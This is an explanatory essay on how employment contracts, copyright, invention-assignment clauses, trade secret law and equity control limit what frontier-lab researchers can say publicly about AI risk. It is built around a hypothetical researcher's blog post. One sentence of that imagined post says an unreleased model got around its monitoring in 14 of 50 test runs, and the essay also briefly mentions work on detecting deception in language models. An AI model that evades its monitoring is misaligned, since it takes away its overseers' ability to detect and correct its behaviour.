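# Who owns a researcher's views on AI risk when they work at a frontier lab

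## What a researcher at an AI lab signs, and what "owning a view" can mean

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frontier labs also employ many of the people who study how such models could do serious harm. These researchers base their views about the danger partly on public evidence and partly on what they see only at work. When they write or speak about it in public, contracts, company policies and employment law determine what their employer can do in response.

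A company can own a text or an invention, and it can hold other powers over a person who expresses a belief, but no contract makes it the owner of the belief. Most of the labs and disputes are in the United States, so most of what follows concerns US law, especially California's.

### The papers, in the order they arrive

Most labs keep their employment documents private, but parts of them have become public through lawsuits, a criminal prosecution, leaks and the few policies that companies publish.

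The offer letter normally comes first. It lists the job, the salary and the proposed grant of shares, and makes the offer conditional on the researcher signing further documents. A US offer letter usually also states that the employment is "at will", which means either side may end it at any time. Most of the letter's terms stop applying when the job ends.

The confidentiality and invention assignment agreement matters most for what a researcher writes. The researcher promises to keep company information secret and gives the company ownership of the inventions, and often other work, that they produce. Every xAI employee must sign one, and the agreement's terms appear in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer whom the company accuses of taking trade secrets. The agreement defines confidential information to include trade secrets, ideas, know-how, "any other work product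 of any nature" and any non-public information that a competitor could use against xAI. Employees may not disclose, use or publish any of this "during and after" the job unless their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it.

The invention half can also be broad. Elinfonet's *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement*, a generic template and not any lab's contract, covers "inventions, ideas, and concepts" that an employee conceives, alone or with others, "during employment", a wider phrase than "during working hours", if they relate to the company's actual or anticipated business. Another generic template, from UseJunior, excludes inventions that the law reserves to the employee, which matters a good deal in California. After the job ends, such an agreement generally stops covering new inventions, but the company keeps what it has already acquired and the secrecy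 promise continues. A departing xAI employee may also have to certify that they have returned everything and let the company check personal devices for leftover files.

Google's Employment Agreement contains similar promises, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Staff agree to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and to use it only for Google's benefit. They also agree not to take on other employment or business activity that relates directly to any business Google is in or plans to enter. Because Google is in so many businesses, this rules out a lot of outside technology work.

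Equity documents cover the shares, units or options that a company grants an employee. They set when the equity becomes the employee's, when the holder may sell it and what happens to it when the employee leaves. They apply for as long as the person holds the equity, which can be until years after the job ends.

An arbitration agreement moves later disputes from a judge and jury to a private arbitrator, but it doesn't limit speech. A person accepts OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting a job application, before receiving any offer letter. It covers claims about whistleblowing, retaliation, trade secrets and dismissal, among many others, and it still applies after the job ends. Each employee must bring their case alone, and a win for one isn't binding in anyone else's case. Before the hearing, each side may question three witnesses of fact under oath, plus the other side's experts,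 unless the arbitrator allows more. Staff can still report to government agencies, and the agreement exempts claims that federal statutes keep out of arbitration.

Either side may also ask a court for a temporary order while arbitration is pending, for example to enforce a promise designed to prevent irreparable harm. Secrecy promises fit that description well. xAI has its employees agree in advance that any "threatened or actual violation" of their agreement would cause the company immediate and irreparable injury.

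Employees receive handbook policies in their first days of work. Ding signed Google's Code of Conduct the day after he started. These policies cover social media, side projects, publication, confidentiality and raising concerns. The company can usually rewrite them without negotiating, and most stop applying when the employee leaves. An employer can discipline someone for breaking a policy, but an employee who relies on one may have no right to sue over it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside the labs, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they grant them explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

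The last document a researcher may sign is a separation agreement. The company offers a departing employee money or some other benefit, and in return the employee gives up legal claims and sometimes accepts limits on speech, which may have no end date. Employees who decline can ordinarily keep what they have already earned, but the exit papers from OpenAI (2024) made even that depend on signing.

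### Dismissal and shares

At-will employment is the default rule in every US state except Montana. An employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, except those the law forbids, such as race or retaliation for a report protected by statute. AIWI notes that at-will clauses are standard at American technology companies and typically leave management's discretion intact. ABC News reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Under at-will employment, OpenAI did not have to prove its case to anyone first. In Britain, an employer must show a fair reason for dismissing an employee who has served a qualifying period.

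A researcher who is dismissed loses a salary, but at a frontier lab the shares may be worth far more. Companies grant shares that vest, meaning that the employee earns them in stages. If 4,000 shares vest evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after two years keeps 2,000 and loses the rest. The threat of losing unvested shares gives any employer a hold over current staff. Vested shares ought to be safe from that threat, since the employee has already earned them.

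Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell, though. No stock exchange lists them, and the equity documents usually forbid holders to sell without the company's consent. Instead, staff get tender offers, which are occasional sales in which the company finds a buyer and sets the terms. Fortune (2024) described one at OpenAI, in which the investment group SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Only people whose units OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier could take part, and each could sell at most $10 million. If holders offered more stock than SoftBank wanted, current employees would have priority over former ones.

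A company that decides when shares can be sold and who can sell them has leverage. Without cancelling any shares, it can leave someone with a fortune on paper that they cannot spend. xAI's suit against Li is evidence that a lab treats access to sales as a favour. The company says it arranged a sale of more than $4.7 million of his shares in mid-2025, and then another $2.2 million at his request, because it valued his contributions and wanted to keep him. A company can also withhold such a favour from a critic, although the Li case contains no example of this.

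The strength of this hold depends on whether the lab's shares are publicly traded. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years, so their staff can sell vested shares on the stock market, subject to insider-trading rules. Anthropic listed only recently. In February 2026 it was still planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*, 2026), and in October its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) confirmed that its main class of stock had no public market. It closed its public offering on November 20, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early hires presumably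 hold much more than recent ones.

Those employees cannot sell everything at once. A lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set time after a listing, still covers most of the stock. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches can be sold from December 15 and over the following year. A lock-up gives management less leverage than a tender offer does, because the company has published the schedule in its prospectus and the first-day release treated former staff like current ones. Unvested shares remain a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Still, Palazzolo reasonably raised the question of departures on the day trading began, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*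 OpenAI is still private, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its expected listing in 2027.

### Why the First Amendment does not help

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids only the government from abridging the freedom of speech, so a private company can dismiss a person for an opinion without violating the Constitution. The Supreme Court restated this limit in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a case about a private operator of public-access television channels. A researcher at a federal agency or a state university has more protection. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Court sided with a teacher whom a school board had dismissed over a letter to a newspaper. Courts have since weighed a public employee's interest in speaking on public matters against the employer's interest in running its service.

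In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected a version of the argument that a court order enforcing a promise of silence is government censorship because a court is part of the government. Two newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then printed his name. The Court held that the First Amendment did not shield them from his claim, because the law of promises applied to everyone alike and the newspapers had taken the restriction on themselves. A researcher who signs a secrecy agreement is in much the same position. Congress or a state may still pass statutes that protect particular kinds of speech from private employers, and California has several.

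### Four questions inside one phrase

The question of whether a lab "owns" a researcher's view combines four separate questions. The company's power comes from a different source in each, and some of these powers end before others.

| Question | Where the company's power comes from | After the job ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the text or idea? | Copyright law and the invention assignment agreement | The company keeps what it already owns |
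| Who may disclose the facts behind it? | The secrecy promise and trade secret law | The duty continues |
| Who may punish the opinion? | At-will employment, any promise not to criticise, control of share sales | Dismissal is no longer possible; the other two can continue |
| In whose name is it spoken? | Handbook policies and the law on who may represent a company | A former employee still may not pose as a spokesperson |

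A lab can have no claim to an essay on AI risk that a researcher writes at home and still keep its other powers over it. If one paragraph rests on an internal test, the researcher's promise of secrecy still applies to the test. This can be so even if the result would be useless to a rival. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help someone copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage.

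If the essay leaves out the test result and contains only public facts and the author's own judgement, the lab can still dismiss the author unless a statute forbids it. Saunders gives a hypothetical example of such a dismissal as bad conduct, in which a company fires an employee over a research paper that criticises the AI industry in general and uses only public information. Neither ownership nor secrecy is at issue in that case. If the author signs the essay as a member of the lab's safety team, readers may take it for the lab's position, so the lab has grounds to object to the signature even if it doesn't object to the argument.

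Real disputes tend to mix these questions, so an imaginary one is useful for keeping them apart. A safety researcher at a frontier lab in California publishes a short post on her personal blog one Saturday. It has five sentences:

- (a) "I think there is roughly a one in ten chance that AI causes a catastrophe in my lifetime."
- (b) "My employer is being reckless."
- (c) "In last week's tests, our unreleased model got around its monitoring in 14 runs out of 50."
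- (d) "Here is a better way to measure that danger, which I worked out at home."
- (e) "Lawmakers should pass the AI safety bill now in front of them."

She wrote the post on her own laptop without asking anyone at the lab for permission. It was published under her name, and the blog's profile page mentions where she works. She has been at the lab for three years and holds vested and unvested shares. She has signed all the usual papers except a separation agreement, which the lab would offer her only if she left.

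## Whether a lab can own an essay or an idea

A lab could try to claim part of the Saturday blog post under copyright law, which gives employers ownership of what staff write as part of their jobs. It could also try the invention assignment agreement, which can cover work done at home and unwritten ideas.

### Who owns the text

US copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea. Under section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, it never extends to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Kozinski (2010), writing for the federal appeals court that covers California, explained in *Mattel, Inc. v. MGA Entertainment, Inc.* that the first person to express an idea would otherwise have a monopoly over it. He pointed out that Degas can't prohibit other artists from painting ballerinas. A lab that owned an essay putting the chance of an AI catastrophe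 at one in ten could not use copyright to stop anyone, including the essay's writer, from arguing for the same figure in other words.

Copyright protection also shrinks when there are few ways to express something. Kozinski called protection in such cases "thin", meaning that only a virtually identical copy infringes. Sentence (a) of the post only states a number and is too short and plain for anyone to own by itself, so the relevant copyright is the one in the post as a whole.

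The copyright in an essay normally belongs to the person who wrote it. The exception is a work made for hire, which section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines to include "a work prepared by an employee within the scope of his or her employment". Under section 201(b), the employer is considered the author of such a work and owns the copyright from the start, unless both sides have signed an agreement to the contrary. The employee therefore can't keep the copyright by refusing to transfer it.

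The Act does not define the scope of employment. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court took the meaning of "employee" from the general law of agency, the rules on when one person acts for another, and lower courts have taken their test of scope from the same place. It has three parts:

- The work is of the kind that the employer hired the person to do.
- The person did it substantially within the hours and places of the job.
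- The person did it at least partly to serve the employer.

An employer that claims a text generally has to prove all three. For a safety researcher, they would probably come out as follows.

| Text | Kind of work | Time and place | Purpose | Likely owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal memo warning that a safety test is too weak | Part of the job, even if nobody asked for it | Working hours, company systems | To improve the lab's testing | The lab |
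| Post on the company's blog under the researcher's name | Part of the job once the lab agrees to run it | Mostly working hours | To inform the public on the lab's behalf | The lab |
| Conference paper on a project at the lab | The core of the job | Mostly working hours, with some late nights | To advance the lab's research as well as the author's career | The lab |
| Weekend essay on AI risk in general | Close to the job, but usually outside it | Own time, own laptop | The author's own | The researcher |

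The weekend essay is the only hard case, because writing at home doesn't settle who owns the work. In *Shaul v. Cherry Valley-Springfield Central School District* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a teacher's tests and homework problems belonged to the school district because preparing them was part of his job, even though he did some of it on nights and weekends. In *Avtec Systems v. Peiffer* (1994), a programmer at a space-related computing company wrote a program at home for simulating satellite orbits. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the agency test, and the programmer eventually kept his program, even though it was close to his job. An essay that a researcher drafts on Sunday for the lab's next policy paper resembles the teacher's homework problems, but one in which the researcher disagrees with the lab resembles the orbit program, since it is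 hard to say that the researcher wrote it to serve the employer.

Researchers who come from universities may be used to keeping the copyright in their articles. Professors have long done so by custom, and courts have sometimes treated that custom as an exception to the rule for employees. A company researcher can't count on the same treatment. A paper written jointly with a professor is a partial exception, because under US law each co-owner may publish a joint work without the other's permission. The lab's researcher would still be bound by any promise of confidentiality.

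Owning a text gives a lab fairly modest powers, such as demanding that a website take down a copy or suing whoever posted it. These may achieve little when the text is about danger, as *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004) shows. Someone leaked an archive of staff emails from Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines, and some of the emails discussed technical faults. When students posted the archive, Diebold sent copyright notices to their internet providers. A federal judge in California held that publishing the emails about possible faults was fair use, the copyright exception for purposes such as criticism and news, and that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights. A lab that used copyright against a leaked safety memo would face the same fair use argument, so it would do better to rely on the author's promise of secrecy.

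### What the assignment agreement adds

A contract can transfer things that copyright doesn't cover. xAI's employee agreement defines "Inventions" to include "ideas", "discoveries" and "other works of authorship", as well as software, formulas and designs. Under this definition, an essay and an idea about how to test a model are both inventions.

The list comes from the part of the agreement on secrecy. The agreement also has a narrower term, "Company Inventions", and xAI's complaint against Li doesn't quote the clause that transfers ownership. Contracts of this type normally use a defined term in the same sense throughout, so xAI presumably couldn't claim to own anything outside the list. xAI has not tried to use the list to claim ownership in the Li case. It pleads breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, unlawful access to data and fraud, all over files that it says Li copied. It says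 Li has written numerous articles on AI, but it doesn't claim to own any of them.

Such wide definitions are common. In *The New Cognitive Property*, Lobel (2015) describes agreements that assign every innovation to the employer, "whether patentable or nonpatentable", and whether or not copyright could cover it. She argues that employers use contracts to control knowledge that patent and copyright law deliberately leave free. In 2014, for instance, the Supreme Court rejected patent claims on a computerised escrow service because they amounted to an abstract idea. An employee can still promise abstract ideas to an employer, but the contract binds only the people who signed it. A lab can therefore enforce its contractual right to an unpatented idea against its researcher, but not against a stranger who reads about the idea and uses it.

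What an agreement covers depends on its wording, and the fullest judicial discussion of that wording comes from a dispute over Bratz dolls. Carter Bryant designed clothes and hair styles for collectible Barbies at Mattel. In August 2000, while he still worked there, he pitched the idea for Bratz to a competitor, MGA. His contract assigned to Mattel all "inventions" that he conceived "at any time during my employment". Its definition of inventions included discoveries, designs, know-how and formulae, but did not mention ideas. The trial judge held that the contract clearly covered both ideas and work done at home. After a jury found that Bryant had thought of the names and made the first sketches while at Mattel, the judge gave Mattel the Bratz trademarks and barred MGA from selling almost all of its female Bratz dolls.

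The appeals court threw out those orders. Kozinski thought the word "inventions" could be read to include ideas or to exclude them. Most items on the list were concrete, whereas ideas are "ephemeral", and courts avoid readings that make one item in a list markedly unlike the rest. Mattel's contracts with other employees also listed "ideas" separately, which suggested that "inventions" alone didn't cover them. But know-how, another item on the list, isn't very concrete either, and Bryant had assigned what he "conceived" as well as what he built.

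The phrase about time was just as unclear. It could mean the whole period of Bryant's employment, including nights and weekends, or only his working hours. One employee testified that people who designed dolls at home at night owned them, while another said that everything she did while working for Mattel belonged to Mattel. Mattel argued that its contract had to cover work done outside the job, because copyright law already gave it whatever staff wrote within the job. Kozinski answered that even if the contract covered only work done within the job, it added to Mattel's rights under copyright law, because it covered more than copyrightable works. He held that a jury should decide what the phrase meant. Howell (2012), in *Whose Invention Is It Anyway?*, reports that the employee's side eventually won.

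A careful lawyer can remove both ambiguities with a few words, and xAI's agreement, which explicitly lists ideas, has already removed the first. Kozinski also wrote that even if Mattel owned the two names, it was unfair to give Mattel a billion-dollar brand that MGA had built largely by its own efforts. That objection is harder to avoid by rewording a contract. Someone who leaves a lab to found a safety-testing organisation could raise it if the lab later claimed the founding idea.

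### An idea in an engineer's head

*Alcatel USA, Inc. v. Brown* is the case people cite for the claim that an employer can own a thought. Evan Brown was a programmer at DSC Communications, a Texas telecoms company that Alcatel later bought. In 1976, eleven years before he joined, he had begun thinking about a program that would turn machine code back into code that programmers can work with. Machine code is what computers run, and few people can read it. Specialists generally thought that nobody could fully automate this conversion. In 1996 Brown told DSC that he had an idea he wanted to pursue, without revealing what it was, and asked for a release from his invention agreement. After a year of negotiation, DSC fired him and sued.

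DSC won, and in 2002 a Texas trial court ruled that Alcatel owned the method, ordered Brown to disclose it in full, and barred him from selling it or developing it for anyone else (Lai, 2003, *Alcatel USA, Inc. v. Brown*). The judge gave no reasons. On appeal, Brown argued that he had not finished conceiving the idea, and that the contract was ambiguous, unconscionable and against public policy. The appeals court rejected all of these arguments in June 2004, according to *Telco owns ex-employee's idea, says appeals court*, a report of the ruling by the law firm publication Out-Law. Brown also had to pay more than $330,000 of the company's legal fees.

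Brown's idea was more closely connected to his job than the popular version suggests, in which a company seizes an unrelated private thought. His agreement covered only inventions "along the lines of the business, work or investigations of the Company" and those that his work there suggested. DSC showed that he had received internal memos about converting code and had done conversion work himself. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Does Your Employer Own Your Thoughts?* (2004) quotes what the reader says is a passage from the appeal ruling. According to that passage, Brown managed the employee whom the company had told to investigate the process he claimed as his own. A web forum comment is weak evidence of what a court wrote, but this one fits the facts in Lai's account.

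Brown had also written to the company that he had "solved" the problem. Salon (2004) reported that this letter served as evidence that his idea was an invention and that he had reached it while working there. He would have had a better case if he had written that he was still working on an old problem.

Lai thinks the court was wrong. He argues that the idea was not an invention under any branch of intellectual property law, because they all require something more definite than a thought. He also says that automatic conversion lay outside the company's business, and that Brown had drawn heavily on knowledge he brought with him. The first argument is the weakest, because parties to a contract can define "invention" more broadly than a statute does, which is Lobel's complaint about these contracts. The other two are factual, and the court had evidence for the company's side on both.

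Employers want such clauses partly because an employee who makes a valuable discovery with company money can threaten to take it elsewhere, which economists call hold-up. In *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues (2025) used the Brown ruling to measure what happens when employers' ownership rights get stronger. Using about 171,000 patents filed between 2003 and 2006, they compared inventors at the same company in the same year, some in states with laws protecting employees' own inventions and some in states without. After the ruling, inventors in the unprotected states were 16 percent less likely to change employers within five years. Their patents also drew on work from a somewhat wider range of organisations, which Armstrong and colleagues interpret as a sign that employers had become more willing to fund research of general use.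 The results give some support to both sides of the argument, since stronger employer ownership seems to discourage people from leaving but may also make companies less guarded about what staff work on. The study covers only patents, so it offers little evidence about people who want to publish a method and give it away.

### California's protection for inventions made at home

Armstrong and colleagues count California among nine states whose laws shielded inventors from the Brown ruling. New York, where several labs have offices, passed a similar law in 2023. California's law, section 2870 of its Labor Code, bars an employer from using an employment agreement to take an invention that the employee developed "entirely on his or her own time" and without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The section has two exceptions, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out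 when they quote it. The employer can still claim an invention that results from work the employee did for the employer, or one that relates, when the employee conceives it or first makes it work, to the employer's business or its "actual or demonstrably anticipated research or development".

The second of these exceptions removes most of the protection for someone whose job and hobby are both AI safety. It applies when an invention relates to the employer's business or research, whatever the employee's own duties are, so it covers more of what staff invent as a lab's research expands. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab spends the week making chips run faster and spends Sundays on ways to detect deception in language models. She has never worked on safety for the lab, but her Sunday work relates to its research because the lab studies deception, or plainly intends to. Section 2870 would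 protect her if she had designed a better bicycle lock instead.

Brown might well have lost in California too, because DSC had looked into automatic conversion and his agreement already had limits much like the two exceptions. At least for people who invent close to their employer's field, California therefore differs less clearly from Texas than Armstrong and colleagues' division of the states implies.

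The other conditions are strict as well. Howell found that courts read these state laws narrowly and take the word "entirely" literally. An evening's work on a company laptop or a few test runs on the lab's computing cluster could be enough to lose the protection. A researcher at a frontier lab might easily slip by asking the company's internal model to check some code, without thinking of the model as equipment. Under section 2872, the employer must tell staff in writing that they own inventions covered by section 2870. But in a lawsuit the employee has to prove that an invention qualifies, so they need dated notes, a separate computer and personal accounts from the beginning.

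Leaving a job can greatly weaken the employer's claim to a researcher's later ideas. Richard Alleshouse resigned from a company that made artificial surfing waves, started a notebook of product ideas the day after his last day, and within three months had applied for patents with a partner. His contract claimed for the company any later invention that his work had "suggested" or that was connected in any way with its business, with no time limit. In *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse*, Taranto (2020) held for a federal appeals court that the clause was void under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids contracts that restrain people from practising their trade. Both sides accepted that Alleshouse had used no confidential information and had conceived the inventions only after he left. No California appeals court had decided the point, so Taranto was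 predicting what the state's judges would do. On his reading, a safety researcher who thinks of a new test the week after resigning can keep it if it doesn't depend on confidential information.

In Britain, under the Patents Act 1977, an invention generally belongs to the employer if it arose from the employee's normal duties and those duties could reasonably have been expected to produce one. A contract can't reduce the employee's rights to other inventions. The chip engineer with the Sunday hobby would therefore have a better case at Google DeepMind in London than at a lab in San Francisco. A safety researcher whose job is designing tests would probably lose in both places.

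### Whether an opinion is an invention

The disputes over Bryant's names and sketches and Brown's method for a program were not about beliefs about the world. Read literally, xAI's list could cover a belief that AI is dangerous, because that is an idea in the ordinary sense of the word, but there are good reasons to doubt that a court would read it that way.

Under the rule Kozinski applied to Mattel's list, an "idea" that appears among processes, formulas, software and techniques most naturally means an idea for making or doing something. A transfer also has to move something from one party to the other. The owner of a method can develop it, license it or try to patent it, but the owner of the opinion that labs are moving too fast could do none of these things, and everyone else would remain free to hold it.

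The remedies for invention claims don't suit opinions either. The Texas court could order Brown to disclose his method and stop developing it for others. An equivalent order about an opinion would forbid someone to express it. A lab that wants someone to stay silent needs their agreement, such as a nondisparagement clause, rather than a claim that their opinion is an invention.

The boundary is less clear when an opinion comes from something more like a tool. Suppose a researcher builds a forecasting model on her own computer and uses it to arrive at her estimate of one in ten. The model is software closely related to her employer's research, so a broad agreement might well assign it to the lab. She could lose the right to publish its code and still be free to tell people that she thinks the chance is one in ten. If the lab pays her to produce such estimates, it also owns her report but not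 her belief about the risk, though the number in the report may be confidential until the lab releases it.

### Who owns the Saturday post

Under copyright law, the wording of the post is almost certainly the researcher's. She wrote it on a Saturday on her own laptop, and she is unlikely to have written it to serve the lab, since it calls the lab reckless. The assignment agreement leaves some doubt. If the agreement covers "works of authorship" at all hours, as xAI's definition might allow, the lab could claim a post about AI risk as an invention related to its business. She could reply that a list of technical work product was never meant to include personal commentary, and that California courts can interpret a doubtful clause against the company that drafted it. She would probably win, and even if she lost, she could make the same points in different words.

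Nobody owns the opinions in sentences (a), (b) and (e). The test result in sentence (c) is a fact, which copyright doesn't cover, so the lab's objection to it would rest on secrecy.

The lab's real claim is to the method announced in sentence (d). If her agreement covers ideas she has outside working hours, section 2870 is unlikely to exempt this one, because a way to measure whether a model can get around its monitoring relates directly to the lab's research. The method may also count as a result of her job, because she presents it as a better way to measure the danger in sentence (c), which ties it to a test she knows about only from work. By writing that she "worked out" the method, she made the same admission Brown made when he told DSC that he had solved his problem. On these facts, the lab would probably own the method as against her and could stop her from selling it or setting up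 a company around it.

If her post explains how the measurement works, the lab cannot stop anyone from using the method unless a patent later covers it. In the United States, an inventor has a year after publishing to apply for a patent. In Europe, publication normally rules out a patent at once, and a lab that had wanted one could try to recover the loss from her. A lab may not want to do so for a safety test that other labs might usefully adopt.

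## Where an opinion ends and confidential information begins

The lab has two possible legal grounds for objecting to the test result in sentence (c) of the Saturday post. Trade secret law protects a fairly narrow kind of information against almost everyone, while the researcher's promise of confidentiality covers far more information but binds only her.

### Trade secrets and the wider category around them

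California's trade secret statute and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 define a trade secret in nearly the same way. Information qualifies if it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, easily qualify. So would an unpublished method that cut the cost of training by a third.

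Information is a trade secret only if its value comes from being secret. Suppose managers decide to release a model before the safety team has finished testing it. The lab may want to hide that decision, but a rival couldn't use it to build anything, and embarrassment alone doesn't normally make something a trade secret. Test results are harder to classify. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which California adopted, extends the definition to negative results, such as long and expensive research showing that a process doesn't work. A lab could argue that a failed way of monitoring a model fits this description, since a rival that knew of the failure could avoid repeating it.

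A lab relying on a confidentiality agreement doesn't need to make that argument. xAI's definition of confidential information includes all work product, and under a definition that broad, the minutes of the meeting about the early release would be confidential.

| | Trade secret | Contractual confidential information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Information that has value because it is secret and that its owner guards | Whatever the contract defines, often almost anything non-public |
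| Example at a lab | A cheaper way to train a model | An internal argument over whether a model is ready |
| Whom it binds | Anyone who takes it improperly, or who receives it knowing of a breach of duty | The people who signed |
| What the company can seek in court | An order to stop, damages, and extra damages for malicious conduct | An order to stop, and losses it can prove |
| When protection ends | When the information becomes generally known | When one of the contract's exceptions applies |

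The difference matters to outsiders too. If a researcher sends a trade secret to an expert at a nonprofit, the expert can be liable for passing it on. If the researcher sends the minutes, the expert has broken no promise, so the lab would have to show something more, such as that the expert deliberately induced the researcher's breach. Theft of a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors must prove that the accused meant for someone other than the owner to benefit economically, which would be hard to prove for a public warning about safety.

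California courts put some limit on these contracts. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a state appeals court struck down confidentiality terms that a trading firm had imposed on an employee. The terms defined confidential information so broadly that they would have stopped him from working in his field at all, so in effect they banned him from competing. An AI lab that claimed that everything its staff know about evaluating models is confidential would face the same objection. The case is much less helpful to someone who wants to publish last week's test result, because a lab can protect that with a far narrower clause.

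### What a researcher can take to the next job

Researchers often move between labs, and they remember what they learned at the last one. In some states, a court may stop someone from taking a job on the theory that they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets there. A California appeals court rejected that theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), so a company in the state has to show actual or threatened misuse.

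xAI tried to hold OpenAI responsible for what its recruits might bring. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, a month after suing Li, and accused the company of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI filed an amended complaint in March. It pointed to events in Li's recruitment, such as questions about his past projects and discussions of where he would fit. On June 15, Lin dismissed the case again and didn't allow xAI another attempt. She considered these conversations routine, and reasoned that if they amounted to encouraging theft, an employer would risk a lawsuit whenever it asked a candidate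 about earlier work.

Lin was ruling on OpenAI's conduct, and xAI's claims that Li copied files and broke his promises belong to its separate suit against him. Her decision doesn't bind other judges, but the reasoning would apply equally to an independent safety organisation that interviews someone from a lab. The interviewer may ask what the candidate worked on, and the candidate has to decide what to leave out. It is usually safe to say "I worked on detecting deception in language models", but not to give the success rate of the lab's unpublished detector.

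### How an opinion can give away its evidence

A researcher can separate her work history from the lab's files reasonably well. Her judgement about risk is harder to separate, because if she has read the public literature and also watched the internal tests, she may not know how much the tests influenced her conclusion.

Readers may be able to guess roughly how strong the confidential evidence behind a researcher's change of opinion is. Suppose she has said for years that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in fifty. After a month of internal testing she says one in ten, though the public evidence hasn't changed. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the new evidence. Strength is how much more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Her odds have gone from 1:49 to 1:9,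 so a reader who trusts her arithmetic can infer that she has seen evidence with a strength of 49/9, or about 5.4.

The reader doesn't learn what she saw. She may have changed her mind because of a conversation with a friend, and few people revise their beliefs this neatly anyway. The reader can therefore learn very little from one number on one Saturday. But an employee who posted a revised figure after every round of testing would give outsiders a rough measure of the results.

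Refusing to speak can also be informative. *OpenAI exodus*, an account of the 2024 departures from OpenAI, describes someone who answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit, and discusses what that might imply. It also covers Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. Because he was still under a secrecy agreement, he could state his conclusion but could not publish everything behind it.

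An opinion like his probably doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement. Agreements like xAI's forbid staff from using confidential information as well as disclosing it, and a person who bases an opinion on internal tests has, in a sense, used them. But if courts took that literally, a researcher would breach her contract by telling her sister that she was worried about work. A court would more likely ask the lab to identify the information that the opinion conveyed, and "I think there is roughly a one in ten chance" conveys no information about the lab.

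"My employer is being reckless" is less clear, because readers will assume that an employee has reasons. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a libel case, the Supreme Court held that a statement phrased as an opinion can imply facts the speaker hasn't stated. Libel law concerns falsehoods, so the case gives a lab no way to suppress a true criticism, but it does show that saying "I think" doesn't settle whether someone has communicated a fact. Still, the fact implied by "reckless" is probably too vague to count as confidential information, because it could be a failed test, a rushed launch or a bad meeting.

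In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose text appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Newton, in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, objected that people who called the company reckless were offering few details. The complaint is fair from a reader's point of view, because a careful insider with strong evidence and a careless one with none can write the same sentence if both stay vague. But the signatories argued that confidentiality agreements covered the details. They asked companies not to retaliate against staff who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

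### The test result, and three softer versions

Sentence (c) is specific: "In last week's tests, our unreleased model got around its monitoring in 14 runs out of 50." It reveals that the model exists, when the lab tested it and how often the monitoring failed. The researcher learned all of this at work and none of it is public, so she has almost certainly broken her promise of confidentiality. It is no defence that the sentence is true or appears on a personal blog.

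A trade secret claim would be weaker, because a rival couldn't learn from the failure rate how the model or the monitoring works, although the existence and timing of an unreleased model might have some value. In practice, the lab could dismiss her and ask a court to order her to take the sentence down. Damages would be harder to get, since the lab would have to prove a financial loss, and California doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract. Her position could be quite different if she had sent the same sentence to a suitable government agency, because some statutes protect such reports even when a contract forbids them.

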